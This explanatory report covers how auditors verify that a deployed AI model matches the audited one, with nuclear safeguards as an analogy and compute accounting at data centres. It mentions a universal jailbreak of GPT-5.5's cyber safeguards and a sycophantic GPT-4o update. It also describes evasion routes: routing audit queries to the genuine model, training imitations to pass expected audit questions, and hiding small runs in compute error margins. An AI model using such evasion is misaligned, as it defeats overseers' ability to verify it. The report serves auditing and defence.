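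An auditor who confirmed that everyone was using the same weights would still not know what a particular customer could do with them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety document published with that model, contains two examples. GPT-5.5 Pro has the same underlying model as GPT-5.5 but uses extra computing power on each answer. OpenAI generally treats GPT-5.5's safety results as good evidence about Pro, but it tested Pro separately where it thought the extra computing power could matter. OpenAI's filters also block ordinary users from getting some hacking help that vetted security specialists can get.

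### How the match can fail

Configuration drift is a change in a working system that makes an audit's findings outdated or incomplete while the system's name stays the same. One example from Brundage and colleagues is a routing rule that sends some users to another model at certain times of day. They also use the term when an auditor tests a trial set-up that never matched the product. Innocent changes after an audit, test versions that differ from the product, and deliberate substitution call for different precautions, so it helps to separate them.

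OpenAI made an innocent change to GPT-4o in April 2025. According to Ristea and Mavroudis, a training update gave too much weight to users' short-term approval, which made the model unusually agreeable. OpenAI reversed the update within four days. The model kept the name GPT-4o throughout, so researchers who had tested it a few days earlier couldn't tell whether their findings still applied. Advance notice of the update would have solved most of this problem.

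In a well-known case the same month, the version of a model that was tested differed from the one that was released. When Meta announced its Llama 4 models, it reported that an "experimental chat version" of one of them, Maverick, had scored 1417 on LMArena, a public leaderboard where people vote between two anonymous answers. That score put it in second place, but the Maverick that anyone could download was a different version. LMArena responded that Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental model was customised to appeal to human voters. It published more than 2,000 of the contests, changed its rules and added the downloadable version, which ranked about 32nd. Meta had disclosed that the tested version was experimental, but anyone who saw only the ranking would have credited the downloadable model with the experimental version's score.

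Some resellers of AI models substitute cheaper ones to save money. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) describes a reseller that charged the official price for GPT-5 while its answers matched the pattern of GLM-4-9B, a cheap open model. A developer facing a safety audit would have a different motive, and might show the auditor a more cautious model than the one it sells.

A mismatch alone doesn't prove fraud. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites earlier research in which a third of the Llama services tested deviated from the reference weights. Providers often quantize models, storing the weights less precisely to save memory, and many would consider that ordinary engineering.

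### The final version of GPT-5.5

Before GPT-5.5's release in April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute tested the safeguards meant to stop people using the model for hacking. After six hours of expert work, the institute had a universal jailbreak, a single method that got past the safeguards on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied. It also worked in longer tasks where the model acted as an agent. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but the version it gave the institute had a configuration problem, so the institute couldn't verify that the final safeguards worked.

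OpenAI reports that other outside testers also attacked the safeguards, and that the launch configuration blocked every serious hacking jailbreak they had found and verified. This is useful evidence, but it covers only those testers' jailbreaks, not the institute's. Blocking known attacks also doesn't show that a skilled team would fail to find a new one in another six hours.

Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) concluded that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release. This slightly understates the evidence, since outsiders tested the later configurations, but the public has only OpenAI's account of their results. The institute could have tested the public product after launch, but by then anyone could have exploited any remaining weakness.

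An auditor can reduce the risk of a faulty test version with a short trial on the first day. For example, Larkfield could supply 50 requests that its newest filters should block, and the auditor could send them to the test version. If 20 got through, both sides would know something was wrong while they still had time to fix it. The auditor should repeat the trial each time Larkfield supplies an update.

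### Five ways to check

The table lists five checks, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Check | What it can prove | What the developer must provide | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written assurance | Who takes responsibility for the claim | A signed statement | Whether the statement is true |
| Version log | Which changes staff recorded, and when | Dated records of every component | Changes that nobody recorded |
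| Hash of the weights | That two files are identical | A hash recorded in advance and a supervised recalculation | Which file answers customers; prompts, filters and tools |
| Comparison of outputs | That the live service has changed | A reference sample or a trusted copy | The cause of a change; small or rare changes |
| Hardware attestation | Which software and weights produced an answer | Suitable chips and signed records | Anything outside the protected hardware; flaws in the chip |

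The order is only approximate. A hash can confirm exactly which file was audited, while comparing outputs provides uncertain evidence about the service customers use. An auditor will often want both.

### Statements, logs and hashes

The value of a written assurance depends on its wording. OpenAI describes the GPT-5.5 version it gave the institute as a "representative" launch checkpoint, which could mean an identical model or only a similar one. Larkfield's auditor should ask a named manager to sign a statement that the weights, standing instructions, filters, tools and routing are identical to the product's, or that lists every difference. A manager who could be liable if the statement is false has a reason to check it before signing. But a signature offers little protection against a mistake that nobody at the company has noticed.

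A version log might record that an engineer loosened Model A's hacking filter at 14:10 on 3 March. The auditor can compare the latest entries with the live settings and ask engineers about any changes missing from the log.

OpenAI gives outsiders a very limited version record. It attaches a code called a system fingerprint to answers from its programming interface, to indicate which configuration produced them. Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 observations for six model names over two months. None had a stable fingerprint, including dated versions that customers choose because they are supposed to stay fixed. An outsider therefore can't use the code to link an audit finding to a single lasting configuration. These results don't show that OpenAI changed the weights, because a new code may reflect only a change in server software.

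A cryptographic hash is a short string of characters that a standard formula calculates from a file. Changing even one weight produces a completely different string, and nobody can work backwards from the string to the weights. Larkfield can therefore identify Model A precisely without revealing it:

1. Before the audit, Larkfield calculates the hash of Model A's weights and gives it to the auditor.
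2. The auditor watches Larkfield recalculate the hash from the file it loads for the tests.
3. After release, on a date the auditor chooses, Larkfield recalculates it from the file on its live servers.

If all three hashes match, Larkfield used the same file each time. Recording the hash in advance prevents Larkfield from deciding afterwards which model it meant. The auditor still has to trust that the servers use the file Larkfield hashed, and that no other servers handle customer requests.

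*Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) points out that a hash is only an identifier. Someone given the hash of a secret program can confirm that a program with that hash is running, but not what it does. The hash of Model A is therefore useful mainly because the auditor has tested Model A.

Hashes can also be too strict. If Larkfield quantizes Model A to run it more cheaply, the hash of its weights will change completely even if its answers barely do. That hash also won't change if Larkfield adds a filter or tool, so Larkfield could hash each component separately and give the auditor the full list. If only the hash of the standing instructions changed, the auditor would know which tests to repeat.

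### Comparing outputs

An auditor can also question the live service and compare its answers with those from the audit, though the texts will rarely be identical even if the model is the same. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) sent 100 questions to two open models, both through several providers and on their own copies, with the models set to choose the most likely word each time. The providers' answers never matched the local ones exactly, probably because of differences in hardware and software. So the auditor has to compare how often different answers occur.

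*One Token Is Enough* uses the fact that language models are bad at choosing at random. Different models tend to give different answers, so even one-word answers can help identify a model. Suppose the auditor asks Model A for a random number from 1 to 10 in 200 separate chats, and it answers 7 in 120 of them (60%). Three months later, the auditor asks the live service the same question in another 200 chats and gets 7 in 90 of them (45%). The auditor then needs to work out whether chance could explain the difference.

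If nothing had changed, the best estimate of the true rate would be 210 out of 400, or 52.5%. The standard error of the difference between the two samples would then be

√(0.525 × 0.475 × (1/200 + 1/200)) ≈ 0.050

The observed difference of 0.15 is three times the standard error. A difference at least this big would occur by chance only about 0.3% of the time, so the auditor has good evidence that something changed.

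A partial substitution is much harder to detect. Suppose Larkfield secretly sends 10% of questions to a cheaper model that picks 7 only 10% of the time. The overall rate of 7s falls from 60% to 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 10% = 55%. With 200 answers in each sample and the usual 5% threshold for false alarms, the auditor has only about a 17% chance of detecting this. For an 80% chance, the auditor would need about 1,530 answers in each sample.

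Frequent checks also need a stricter threshold. If an auditor compares fresh samples every week and each comparison has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 93% (1 − 0.95⁵²). A 0.1% threshold lowers that to about 5%, but the auditor then needs larger samples to detect real changes.

Even a clear result doesn't show what caused it. A new standing instruction could change Model A's favourite number while the weights stayed the same. *Ventor-QTest* (2026), which compares hosted models with a trusted reference, notes that queries alone aren't enough to tell harmless engineering from a broken promise. Larkfield could also retrain Model A to be better at hacking without affecting how it picks numbers, so the auditor should repeat some of the original safety tests.

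### What research on substitution has found

Simple tests work fairly well when the models are very different. Cai and colleagues report that software which recognises a model's writing style can tell unrelated models apart about 98% of the time, but does no better than guessing on original and quantized versions of the same model. A standard statistical test could detect some quantized models, but not when the provider used the substitute for only 20% of answers and the genuine model for the rest.

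Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, developed a more sensitive method. They run each answer through a trusted copy of the claimed model and calculate how unlikely that model would be to produce those words. They then adjust for legitimate differences in settings, which tend to shift all the answers together, and count the answers that still look very unusual. In one of their four set-ups, more than 5 such answers out of 200 triggered an alarm.

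In tests on 26 services that appeared to be honest, the method's false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% for any service. In simulations where providers substituted another model for 10% of answers, the method used 200 requests and detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of model and set-up. An audit cost less than 16 cents in fees and took a few minutes on one chip.

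The method had the most trouble detecting the previous release of the same model. When that release came from the developer's own platform and gave long answers with default settings, the method caught it at most 7% of the time, even when it supplied a quarter of 400 answers. This is the most worrying result for a safety auditor, because a developer that wanted to mislead one could substitute a closely related model.

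The method also needs the claimed model's weights, which few outside auditors of closed models have. Larkfield could run the calculation itself, but the auditor would have to trust Larkfield's copy. One provider that added its own standing instructions triggered alarms in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. A customer who only wanted to confirm the weights would find these alarms a nuisance, but a safety auditor would want to know about the instructions.

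A provider can make comparison easier by releasing summaries that a verifier compares with those of the genuine model, as in *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026). The method reliably flagged quantized versions of three models. For the smallest, with 1.5 billion weights, it caught as few as 3.6% of cases on coding questions at a 1% false-alarm rate.

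A dishonest provider could also recognise the auditor's questions and send only those to the genuine model. Ristea and Mavroudis describe a subtler possibility, in which the provider trains a new version to imitate the old one on the questions it expects auditors to ask. Auditors should therefore use ordinary-looking questions, change them often, and send them from customer accounts that Larkfield can't link to the audit.

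### Attestation by hardware

With hardware attestation, the secure enclaves that keep an auditor's questions secret also produce evidence of which model answered them. The chip signs this evidence with a key that the computer's owner can't extract. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a system that connects an audit to later use:

1. The developer loads the encrypted model into an enclave, and the auditor loads the encrypted tests.
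2. The enclave calculates hashes of the model and tests, runs the tests, and signs a record that links the hashes to the score.
3. The parties publish the record in a public log.
4. When the model goes into service, a second enclave compares its hash with the record and stops if they differ.
5. Each answer to a user comes with a signature that links it to the user's question, the model and the audit score.

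If every answer from Model A carried such a signature, customers could notice if Larkfield sent some questions to another model. The system can also quantize a model inside an enclave and sign a record that links the old and new hashes, which avoids the mismatch described earlier.

The prototype ran a quantized version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights on ordinary processors, because its enclaves didn't support AI chips. It produced 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 for an unquantized version on an AI chip without an enclave. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 instead of 12 cents. The quantized model scored 51.4% on a general knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the original, so an audit of the quantized version is only approximate evidence about the original.

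Most of the slowdown came from the ordinary processors. Cai and colleagues ran a similar-sized model on an Nvidia H100 with and without the chip's protected mode. Protection reduced tokens per second by less than 3% with 64 simultaneous requests and by about 15% with a single request. Slowdown is therefore a weak objection to protected mode for models that fit on one chip.

Attestation can cover more than the weights. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft service that publishes the approved versions of the model, its standing instructions and the software that runs it. A filter or router outside the enclave could still change what customers receive. Users also have to trust the chip maker, and researchers have found ways to attack protected hardware.

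Attestation doesn't prevent cherry-picking. Imamura notes that a developer could run many attested audits and publish only the favourable ones, so the auditor still needs to see every run, including those Larkfield abandons.

Attestation also needs the developer's cooperation, because Larkfield decides whether to install the system and which servers it covers. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, rated 20 ways to monitor, verify or control AI models in use, and found that some commercial technology already existed for 15 of them. But none was adequate against a highly capable state that ran the models itself. An auditor who suspects hidden servers would have to investigate what the data centres are running.

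### When a finding expires

Brundage and colleagues propose "live certification", in which an audit's conclusion lists the conditions it depends on and lapses when one of them changes. They acknowledge that there is no agreement on how large a change must be to count. The threshold depends on the claim, as these examples for Larkfield show.

| Finding | Changes that should end it | Changes it can survive |
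|---|---|---|
| Model A's helpful-only version can't write a working attack | New weights, new tools, more computing power per answer | New filters |
| Model A's filters block the attacks in the audit | New weights, filters, standing instructions or routing | A new page design |
| Larkfield followed its release policy this year | Evidence that staff skipped a step | Later updates to Model A |

The contract should require Larkfield to tell the auditor about any change in the middle column before making it. The finding then lapses for the new configuration until the auditor has repeated the relevant tests, which might take an afternoon for a minor update. In an emergency, such as an attack in progress, Larkfield should fix the problem first and report the change within a day.

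If a comparison of outputs reveals a change that Larkfield didn't report, the auditor should suspend the finding rather than mark it false. Larkfield could have five working days to explain the change and provide the logs. If it can't, the finding should end.

Findings also need an expiry date even if the system doesn't change, because attackers keep learning. Three months seems a reasonable limit for a finding about filters. Brundage and colleagues suggest reassessing matters that change more slowly, such as how a company makes safety decisions, once or twice a year.

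A finding about a test version shouldn't apply to the product until someone has shown that the two match. Under this rule, the UK institute's tests could not have supported a claim that GPT-5.5's final safeguards worked.

Unfavourable findings need a different rule. If they also lapsed after every change, Larkfield could get rid of a damaging result by rewording one of Model A's standing instructions. A reported weakness should stay on the record, with a note that Larkfield says the weakness is fixed, until an independent tester has tried the attack on the new version.

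## What nuclear inspection shows about voluntary offers

An auditor can prove that Larkfield's customers use the model it tested and still know nothing about a model Larkfield never mentioned. Nuclear inspectors have faced a similar problem for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), part of the United Nations system, carries out checks called safeguards to verify that governments don't turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. In most countries it has the right to check all nuclear material in peaceful use, but in five it checks only places the government has offered.

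The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty created this difference. It recognises China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States as nuclear-weapon states because each had tested a weapon before 1967. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and must accept safeguards. As the Arms Control Association explains, the treaty doesn't require the five to accept them, but all have signed voluntary offer agreements, which let the IAEA inspect selected civilian facilities.

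### From the list to the inspection

The American offer works in five steps:

1. A company applies to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) for a licence to build a nuclear facility. The NRC nominates the facility for a list of places that the IAEA may select.
2. Federal agencies decide whether the facility has "direct national security significance". If it does, it stays off the list.
3. Congress reviews the updated list. If it has no objections, the State Department sends the list to the IAEA.
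4. The IAEA selects facilities from the list. It may inspect them, or only ask for regular reports on the nuclear material they hold, receive and ship.
5. The government may remove a facility from the list at any time.

The NRC describes the first three steps in its guidance on safeguards. The NRC's *IAEA Safeguards* quotes the clause that permits the fifth step, which lets the government add or remove facilities "as it deems appropriate". The United States therefore controls the list of facilities both before and after the IAEA chooses from it.

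The IAEA has selected very little of what the United States has offered. According to the NRC, more than 250 facilities with NRC licences have been on the list of eligible facilities since the agreement took effect in 1980. The IAEA inspected only 13 of them between 1980 and 2005: six commercial power reactors, five fuel factories and two projects that diluted weapons-grade uranium. (Elsewhere the NRC gives the total as 12.) Four facilities currently send accounting reports. These figures leave out the Department of Energy's sites, some of which are also eligible.

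The IAEA applied safeguards at a total of ten facilities across all five states in 2023, according to its *Safeguards Statement for 2023* (2024). Hiroshima for Global Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2024* (2024) notes that the agency doesn't publish how many inspections it carries out there. The table shows which kinds of facility were under safeguards in 2019, based on an earlier report by the same organization. The Additional Protocol in the third column is an extra agreement that gives inspectors more information and access.

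| State | Voluntary offer took effect | Current Additional Protocol took effect | Facilities under safeguards in 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 1989 | 2002 | Power reactor, research reactor, enrichment plant |
| France | 1981 | 2004 | Fuel factory, reprocessing plant, enrichment plant |
| Russia | 1985 | 2007 | Storage facility |
| United Kingdom | 1978, replaced in 2020 | 2020 | Enrichment plant, two storage facilities |
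| United States | 1980 | 2009 | Storage facility |

Enrichment and reprocessing plants are the most sensitive of these, because they can make material for bombs. The British and American offers cover civilian facilities in general, apart from those the government excludes for national security, while China, France and Russia choose which civilian facilities to offer. But a broad offer doesn't guarantee much inspection. Of the three countries with one or two kinds of facility in the table, the United States had the longest list, yet the IAEA was applying safeguards at only one American site.

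### Why the five states made these offers

President Lyndon Johnson announced the American offer in December 1967, while governments were still negotiating the treaty. West Germany, Japan and other countries with growing nuclear industries feared that inspections would burden their companies and expose commercial secrets, while American competitors faced neither problem. By accepting inspections of its own civilian plants, the United States could show that it was willing to accept the same burden and risk.

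The offers probably made the treaty easier to accept, but they created equality more in principle than in practice. A Japanese power company could expect regular inspections, while most American companies on the list never had to undergo one.

The IAEA has other reasons for choosing particular facilities. It considers whether choosing a facility would satisfy the state's obligations under another agreement, such as a condition that a uranium supplier attached to a sale. It also looks for chances to practise new inspection methods or use new equipment. Finally, it may save effort by checking material in one of the five states before it is shipped to a country where the IAEA would have to check it anyway.

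None of these reasons involves finding out whether the five states make nuclear weapons. The treaty recognises them as nuclear-weapon states, and they make the weapons at military sites outside the agreements. It therefore makes sense for the IAEA to spend little of its inspection budget in these states. An inspector who finds all the fuel at an American reactor learns about that reactor, and may improve a method for use elsewhere, but learns nothing about the American weapons programme.

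### What the inspectors can conclude

The IAEA words its conclusions to match its access. For 2024, it concluded that material under safeguards in selected facilities in the five states "remained in peaceful activities or had been withdrawn from safeguards" as the agreements allow. It repeated this conclusion for 2025, according to El Balad's *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*. The IAEA acknowledges that it doesn't have access to every nuclear facility in these states.

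The International Atomic Energy Agency's conclusion allows for nuclear material to have been withdrawn from safeguards. The American agreement puts no limits on how the government uses its nuclear material, so the United States could withdraw some and the conclusion would still be true. The agency's statement for 2023 says that no material was withdrawn from the selected facilities in France, Russia or the United Kingdom, but it does not say this about China or the United States.

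A similar conclusion about Larkfield would be that each model the auditor selected either had working monitors or had been removed from the audit by Larkfield. Larkfield's investors might find that reassuring, but they would learn nothing from it about Model C if Larkfield had never put that model on the list.

Most other countries have comprehensive safeguards agreements, which cover all nuclear material in all their peaceful activities. The IAEA's figures for 2024 show that even these agreements don't always allow the agency to draw a conclusion about a whole country.

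| Arrangement | Conclusion the IAEA drew | States in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary offer | Material in selected facilities stayed in peaceful use, or left safeguards as agreed | 5 |
| Comprehensive agreement only | Declared material stayed in peaceful use | 31 |
| Comprehensive agreement and Additional Protocol, evaluation unfinished | Declared material stayed in peaceful use | 61 |
| Comprehensive agreement and Additional Protocol, evaluation complete | All nuclear material stayed in peaceful use | 75 |

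Moving from the third row to the fourth can take more than a decade. Morocco's Additional Protocol took effect in 2011, but the IAEA did not conclude that all of Morocco's nuclear material was in peaceful use until its statement for 2024.

In 2024 the IAEA drew no conclusion about 15 states with little or no declared nuclear activity, whose agreements followed an old standard text that suspended most reporting and inspection. The IAEA's board had recognised the text as a weakness in 2005, but the IAEA kept drawing conclusions about such states for many years. It was right to stop, because a small declared programme is a poor reason to assume that a state has no undeclared one.

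### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Before 1991, IAEA inspectors mostly checked what governments had declared. Iraq had joined the treaty and accepted a comprehensive agreement. Inspectors visited its Tuwaitha research centre about twice a year, counted the fuel for its research reactors and found nothing missing. Meanwhile, in undeclared buildings on the same site, Iraqi scientists were working on ways to enrich uranium for a bomb.

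The programme came to light only after Iraq lost the Gulf War. The UN Security Council gave inspectors the power to search anywhere in the country, and satellite images and a defector's information helped them decide where to look. In June 1991, Iraqi guards kept an inspection team out of a military base while trucks carried enrichment equipment away. When the inspectors photographed the trucks, soldiers fired warning shots over their heads. Inspectors later established that Iraq had built a large enrichment plant at Tarmiya and had been designing a weapon.

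The earlier findings about the reactor fuel were accurate, but they were misleading because governments could easily treat them as evidence about Iraq as a whole. Counting the same fuel more carefully would not have helped, because the evidence was in buildings that the inspectors didn't visit.

Comprehensive agreements already gave the IAEA the right to check that a declaration was complete as well as correct, but few ways to do it. The IAEA could demand a special inspection of an undeclared place only if it had grounds for suspicion. In 1993, after samples contradicted North Korea's account of its plutonium, the IAEA demanded access to two sites it suspected of holding nuclear waste, but North Korea refused.

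### The Additional Protocol

The IAEA's board approved a model Additional Protocol in 1997 to make undeclared nuclear work easier to find. Besides its nuclear material, a state that accepts the protocol has to describe, among other things, its uranium mines, research related to the production of nuclear fuel, factories that make parts for enrichment equipment, and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can compare these descriptions with import records, scientific papers and satellite images, and ask about anything that doesn't fit.

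Inspectors also get more access. They can ask to visit any place on a nuclear site with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already there for another inspection. They can wipe surfaces and send the cloth to a laboratory, which can identify tiny uranium particles and measure their enrichment. The IAEA used this type of access at three undeclared locations in Iran, and its 2023 statement discusses man-made uranium particles from one of them.

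Syria shows what can happen when a state has a comprehensive agreement but no Additional Protocol. The IAEA concluded that Syria's declared nuclear material stayed in peaceful use in 2023. The document containing that conclusion also repeats the IAEA's assessment that a building destroyed at Dair Alzour in 2007 was very likely a reactor that Syria should have declared. Both statements can be true, because the first covers only what Syria declared.

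Observing a site from outside has limits too. The IAEA has had no inspectors in North Korea since April 2009, so it studies satellite images. In 2023, it saw a strong flow of water from the cooling system of a new reactor at Yongbyon, and by December the water appeared to be warm. This was consistent with the reactor having started up, but the IAEA couldn't confirm it without access.

The protocol works only where a state accepts it and continues to apply it. By the end of June 2025, it was in force in 144 states, and another 47 states with safeguards agreements had yet to bring it into force, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). Iran applied it provisionally from 2016, then stopped in February 2021. In June 2022 Iran removed the cameras that the IAEA had installed to monitor its commitments under a separate nuclear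 deal, so the IAEA could no longer account continuously for Iran's production of centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. In 2023 Iran also barred several experienced inspectors. An AI developer might similarly reject the auditors who know its systems best.

The five nuclear-weapon states also have versions of the protocol, but these mainly help the IAEA check other countries. For example, the IAEA could use France's record of an equipment export to discover that the buyer had failed to declare it. The American version is broader and generally follows the model text, but it has a large exception for national security.

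### Managed access and the national security exclusion

Under the Additional Protocol, a state can ask for managed access to a sensitive place to protect commercial secrets, keep it safe and secure, or stop knowledge about weapons from spreading. The state might then cover a machine, switch off computer screens, choose the inspectors' route or limit the measurements they take.

However, these arrangements must still let the IAEA do the work needed to give credible assurance that the place contains no undeclared nuclear material or activities. If the state can't provide the access the IAEA wants, it must make every reasonable effort to meet the need another way. A state can therefore cover a machine to hide its shape, but not to keep inspectors from finding out whether it is enriching uranium.

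The national security exclusion in the American protocol has no such condition. The United States can refuse access to activities with direct national security significance, and to places and information associated with them, and it decides for itself what qualifies. This is understandable for a country that is allowed to have nuclear weapons, since inspectors with free access could learn how the weapons work. But the IAEA can't establish anything about an excluded place, and it can't learn from the list of eligible facilities what the government considered and left out.

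Audit contracts can easily blur the line between managed access and exclusions. Suppose an auditor wants to check how Larkfield monitors Model C, but the engineers' office has training secrets on its whiteboards. Under managed access, Larkfield could cover the whiteboards and close unrelated files while the auditor watched live alerts and chose past ones to examine. Under an exclusion for "sensitive research", Larkfield could keep the auditor out of the office altogether. The contract should therefore define any exclusion narrowly and, if Larkfield restricts the auditor's view, require it to prove a disputed claim another way.

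### How the IAEA plans a search

Since inspectors can't search everywhere, the IAEA starts by working out how a state could get enough material for a bomb. It calls each route an acquisition path. One path might begin with fuel from a declared reactor and end at a secret reprocessing plant, while another might use only undeclared facilities. The IAEA estimates how long each path would take, using standard assumptions about the equipment, knowledge and time that a secret plant would require.

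Paths of two years or less count as near-term, and those of five years or more as long-term. The IAEA gives more attention to short paths and those that use highly sensitive material. It then sets a target for detecting each step and chooses inspections, site visits or analysis at headquarters to meet it. By mid-2025, it had used the latest version of this method for 45 states, all of them in the last row of the table of conclusions. It had not yet assessed whether to extend the method to states with voluntary offers.

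An auditor could plan a search for undeclared models in a similar way. Larkfield might run one on servers at East, rent computers under another company's name, or have a business partner run it. For each route, the auditor would ask what Larkfield would need, what traces the route would leave and how quickly Larkfield could start. The time limits would have to be much shorter than the IAEA's, because an engineer can copy a model to another server in minutes, while a secret enrichment plant takes years to build. Regular visits might detect construction but would easily miss a short run, so the auditor would also need records covering the time between visits.

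### What carries over to AI companies

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) is sceptical about using nuclear inspection as a model for AI. It describes the IAEA's system as the most frequently cited model for international AI governance, but points out that the states that cause most concern can decline the Additional Protocol. It adds that politics in the UN Security Council limits the IAEA's independence, and that people who live near nuclear facilities have little influence over how the rules are enforced.

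The objection about refusals is right, but a state that declines the protocol can't get the IAEA's strongest conclusion, and other governments can see why. AI auditors could likewise withhold any conclusion about the whole company when a developer offers only selected models. This would put some pressure on a developer if its customers wanted the company-wide conclusion, but little otherwise.

The paper's deeper reservation is that nuclear inspectors verify physical material, and it argues that AI capabilities have no equivalent. Copying the IAEA without solving this measurement problem would transfer its "institutional form without its epistemic foundation", meaning its offices and procedures but not its means of knowing. This is a strong objection to a treaty that limits what models can do, but a weaker one to auditing a claim such as "every model in this company has monitoring", which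 an auditor can partly check through records and interviews. Auditors can also count chips, which are physical, although a chip, unlike uranium, can switch from one use to another without leaving the building.

The paper also notes that states accept safeguards in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. Most AI developers get nothing comparable for opening their models. The certificate under California's SB 813, for example, gives them only modest help in court. A government could offer more in return by buying AI only from companies that let auditors search beyond a list. That would work best on developers that want government contracts, and the developers that most need an audit may not be among them.

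Auditors of companies could be in a better position than the IAEA in one way. Other countries had to persuade the five nuclear-weapon states to accept inspection, but a legislature can order a company within its jurisdiction to declare every model and can fine it for leaving one out. The political reason for voluntary offers is therefore weaker within one country. It applies again when a government wants to inspect a developer in another country, especially if that developer works on military systems.

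Nuclear history also gives little reason to expect a voluntary offer to widen just because both sides get used to it. The United States has had a list of facilities eligible for inspection since 1980, and the government still controls what goes on it. Elsewhere, the main expansion of inspectors' access came after they failed to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program. OpenAI describes its 2026 agreements with outside assessors as a first phase, and it may well expand them. But an auditor who expects wider access later should have the dates and conditions written into the contract now.

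Larkfield's voluntary offer could be much better than the nuclear version. Larkfield could give the auditor a complete inventory, including the models it wants to exclude. It could also agree to give notice before removing a model the auditor has selected, and to let the auditor report the removal. Most importantly, the auditor's right to request anything the evidence suggests is relevant could extend to models that aren't on the list, under managed access if necessary.

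## Inspecting data centres and accounting for computing power

A model that Larkfield leaves off its inventory still has to run on chips. An auditor who doubts the inventory can therefore examine the data centres and check whether the declared models account for all the computing done there. This approach can rule out very large hidden projects, but it can easily miss small ones because their computing use falls within the margin of error.

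### What opening a site can mean

A developer that offers to "open" a data centre may mean anything from giving a guided tour to providing a mathematical proof of what a job computed. Larkfield owns East and controls all these forms of access there. It rents West from a cloud company, and the last column of the table shows who would control each form of access at that site.

| What the auditor gets | What it shows | What it leaves open | Who controls it at West |
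|---|---|---|---|
| Site visit | The building holds working AI servers | What the servers compute | Cloud company |
| Chip count | The most computing the site could do | How much it did | Cloud company |
| Power records | When the chips were busy | Which model they ran | Cloud company |
| Network records | How much data moved, when and where | The content, if encrypted | Cloud company, for links in and out |
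| Job logs | Which jobs staff recorded, on how many chips and for how long | Jobs missing from the logs | Larkfield, though the cloud company has billing records |
| Proof of a job | A particular job produced a particular result | Every other job | Larkfield, using the cloud company's chips |

A visit is more useful if the auditor brings the building plans. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues suggest checking for rooms that could hold undeclared servers, hidden power cables and unmetered backup generators. Chips are easier to count by the rack. Some Nvidia systems put 72 chips in one rack, so a site with 100,000 chips in such systems would have about 1,390 racks. The auditor could count the racks, open a random sample, and install cameras to check that no one removes chips.

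An auditor whose only contract is with Larkfield might be refused entry to West, because the cloud company owns the building and has other customers to protect. Larkfield could most easily arrange an auditor's access when it negotiates the rental.

However, renting gives the auditor evidence that Larkfield can't easily alter. Baker and colleagues note that the industry normally bills by the chip-hour, which is one chip for one hour. Suppose the cloud company charged Larkfield $36 million at $3 per chip-hour. Larkfield must have rented 12 million chip-hours, so if it declares only 10 million, it must explain the other 2 million. The auditor should get the bills directly from the cloud company and check Larkfield's payment records for other cloud companies it hasn't mentioned.

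### A compute account for one site

Compute accounting means reconciling the computing power a developer has with the uses it declares. Suppose East has 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second. Chips rarely reach their top speed, because they spend time waiting for data and for each other. If they average 40% of it, their utilisation is 40%, and East performs

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.40 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations a day

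or about 3.1 × 10²⁶ in 90 days. Over the same period, the chips provide 100,000 × 24 × 90 = 216 million chip-hours. Larkfield's account might look like this:

| Use of East over 90 days | Chip-hours (millions) | Operations (× 10²⁵) |
|---|---|---|
| Training Model B | 125.0 | 18.0 |
| Research experiments | 50.0 | 7.2 |
| Staff use of Model C | 21.0 | 3.0 |
| Evaluations | 9.2 | 1.3 |
| Total declared | 205.2 | 29.5 |
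| Unexplained | 10.8 | 1.6 |
| Total available | 216.0 | 31.1 |

Only 5% of the computing power is unexplained, but that is about 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations, enough to train a model above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. The gap doesn't prove that Larkfield trained such a model, because crashed jobs, broken chips and poor record-keeping could all explain it. The auditor should ask for the logs and power records of the chips concerned.

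The auditor can check the largest entry in a second way. The EU's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* describes two methods of estimating training compute, one based on the hardware and one on the number of weights. The hardware method gives 1.8 × 10²⁶ operations for Model B, from 125 million chip-hours at 40% utilisation. If Model B has a trillion weights and Larkfield trained it on 30 trillion tokens, the weights-based method also gives 1.8 × 10²⁶, at six operations per weight per token. If the two results had differed widely, Larkfield would have had to explain why. The weights-based method needs adjusting for models that use only some of their weights for each token.

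### Why small runs disappear

The 40% figure is the weakest part of the calculation. Baker and colleagues report that utilisation can vary from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work, the hardware and code quality. The table shows how small an error in East's average would be enough to hide a run.

| Size of hidden run | Share of East's 90-day total | Error in the 40% figure that would conceal it |
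|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations | 0.3% | 0.13 percentage points |
| 10²⁵ (the EU's threshold) | 3.2% | 1.3 percentage points |
| 10²⁶ (the American states' threshold) | 32% | 13 percentage points |

An auditor could plausibly notice that utilisation was 27% instead of 40%, but would struggle to distinguish 38.7% from 40%. Official rules allow much larger errors. WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) explains that developers' estimates of training compute must be accurate to within 30%. For Model B, that would be 5.4 × 10²⁵ operations in either direction. This is precise enough to decide whether most models exceed a threshold, but not to detect that 10²⁵ operations are missing.

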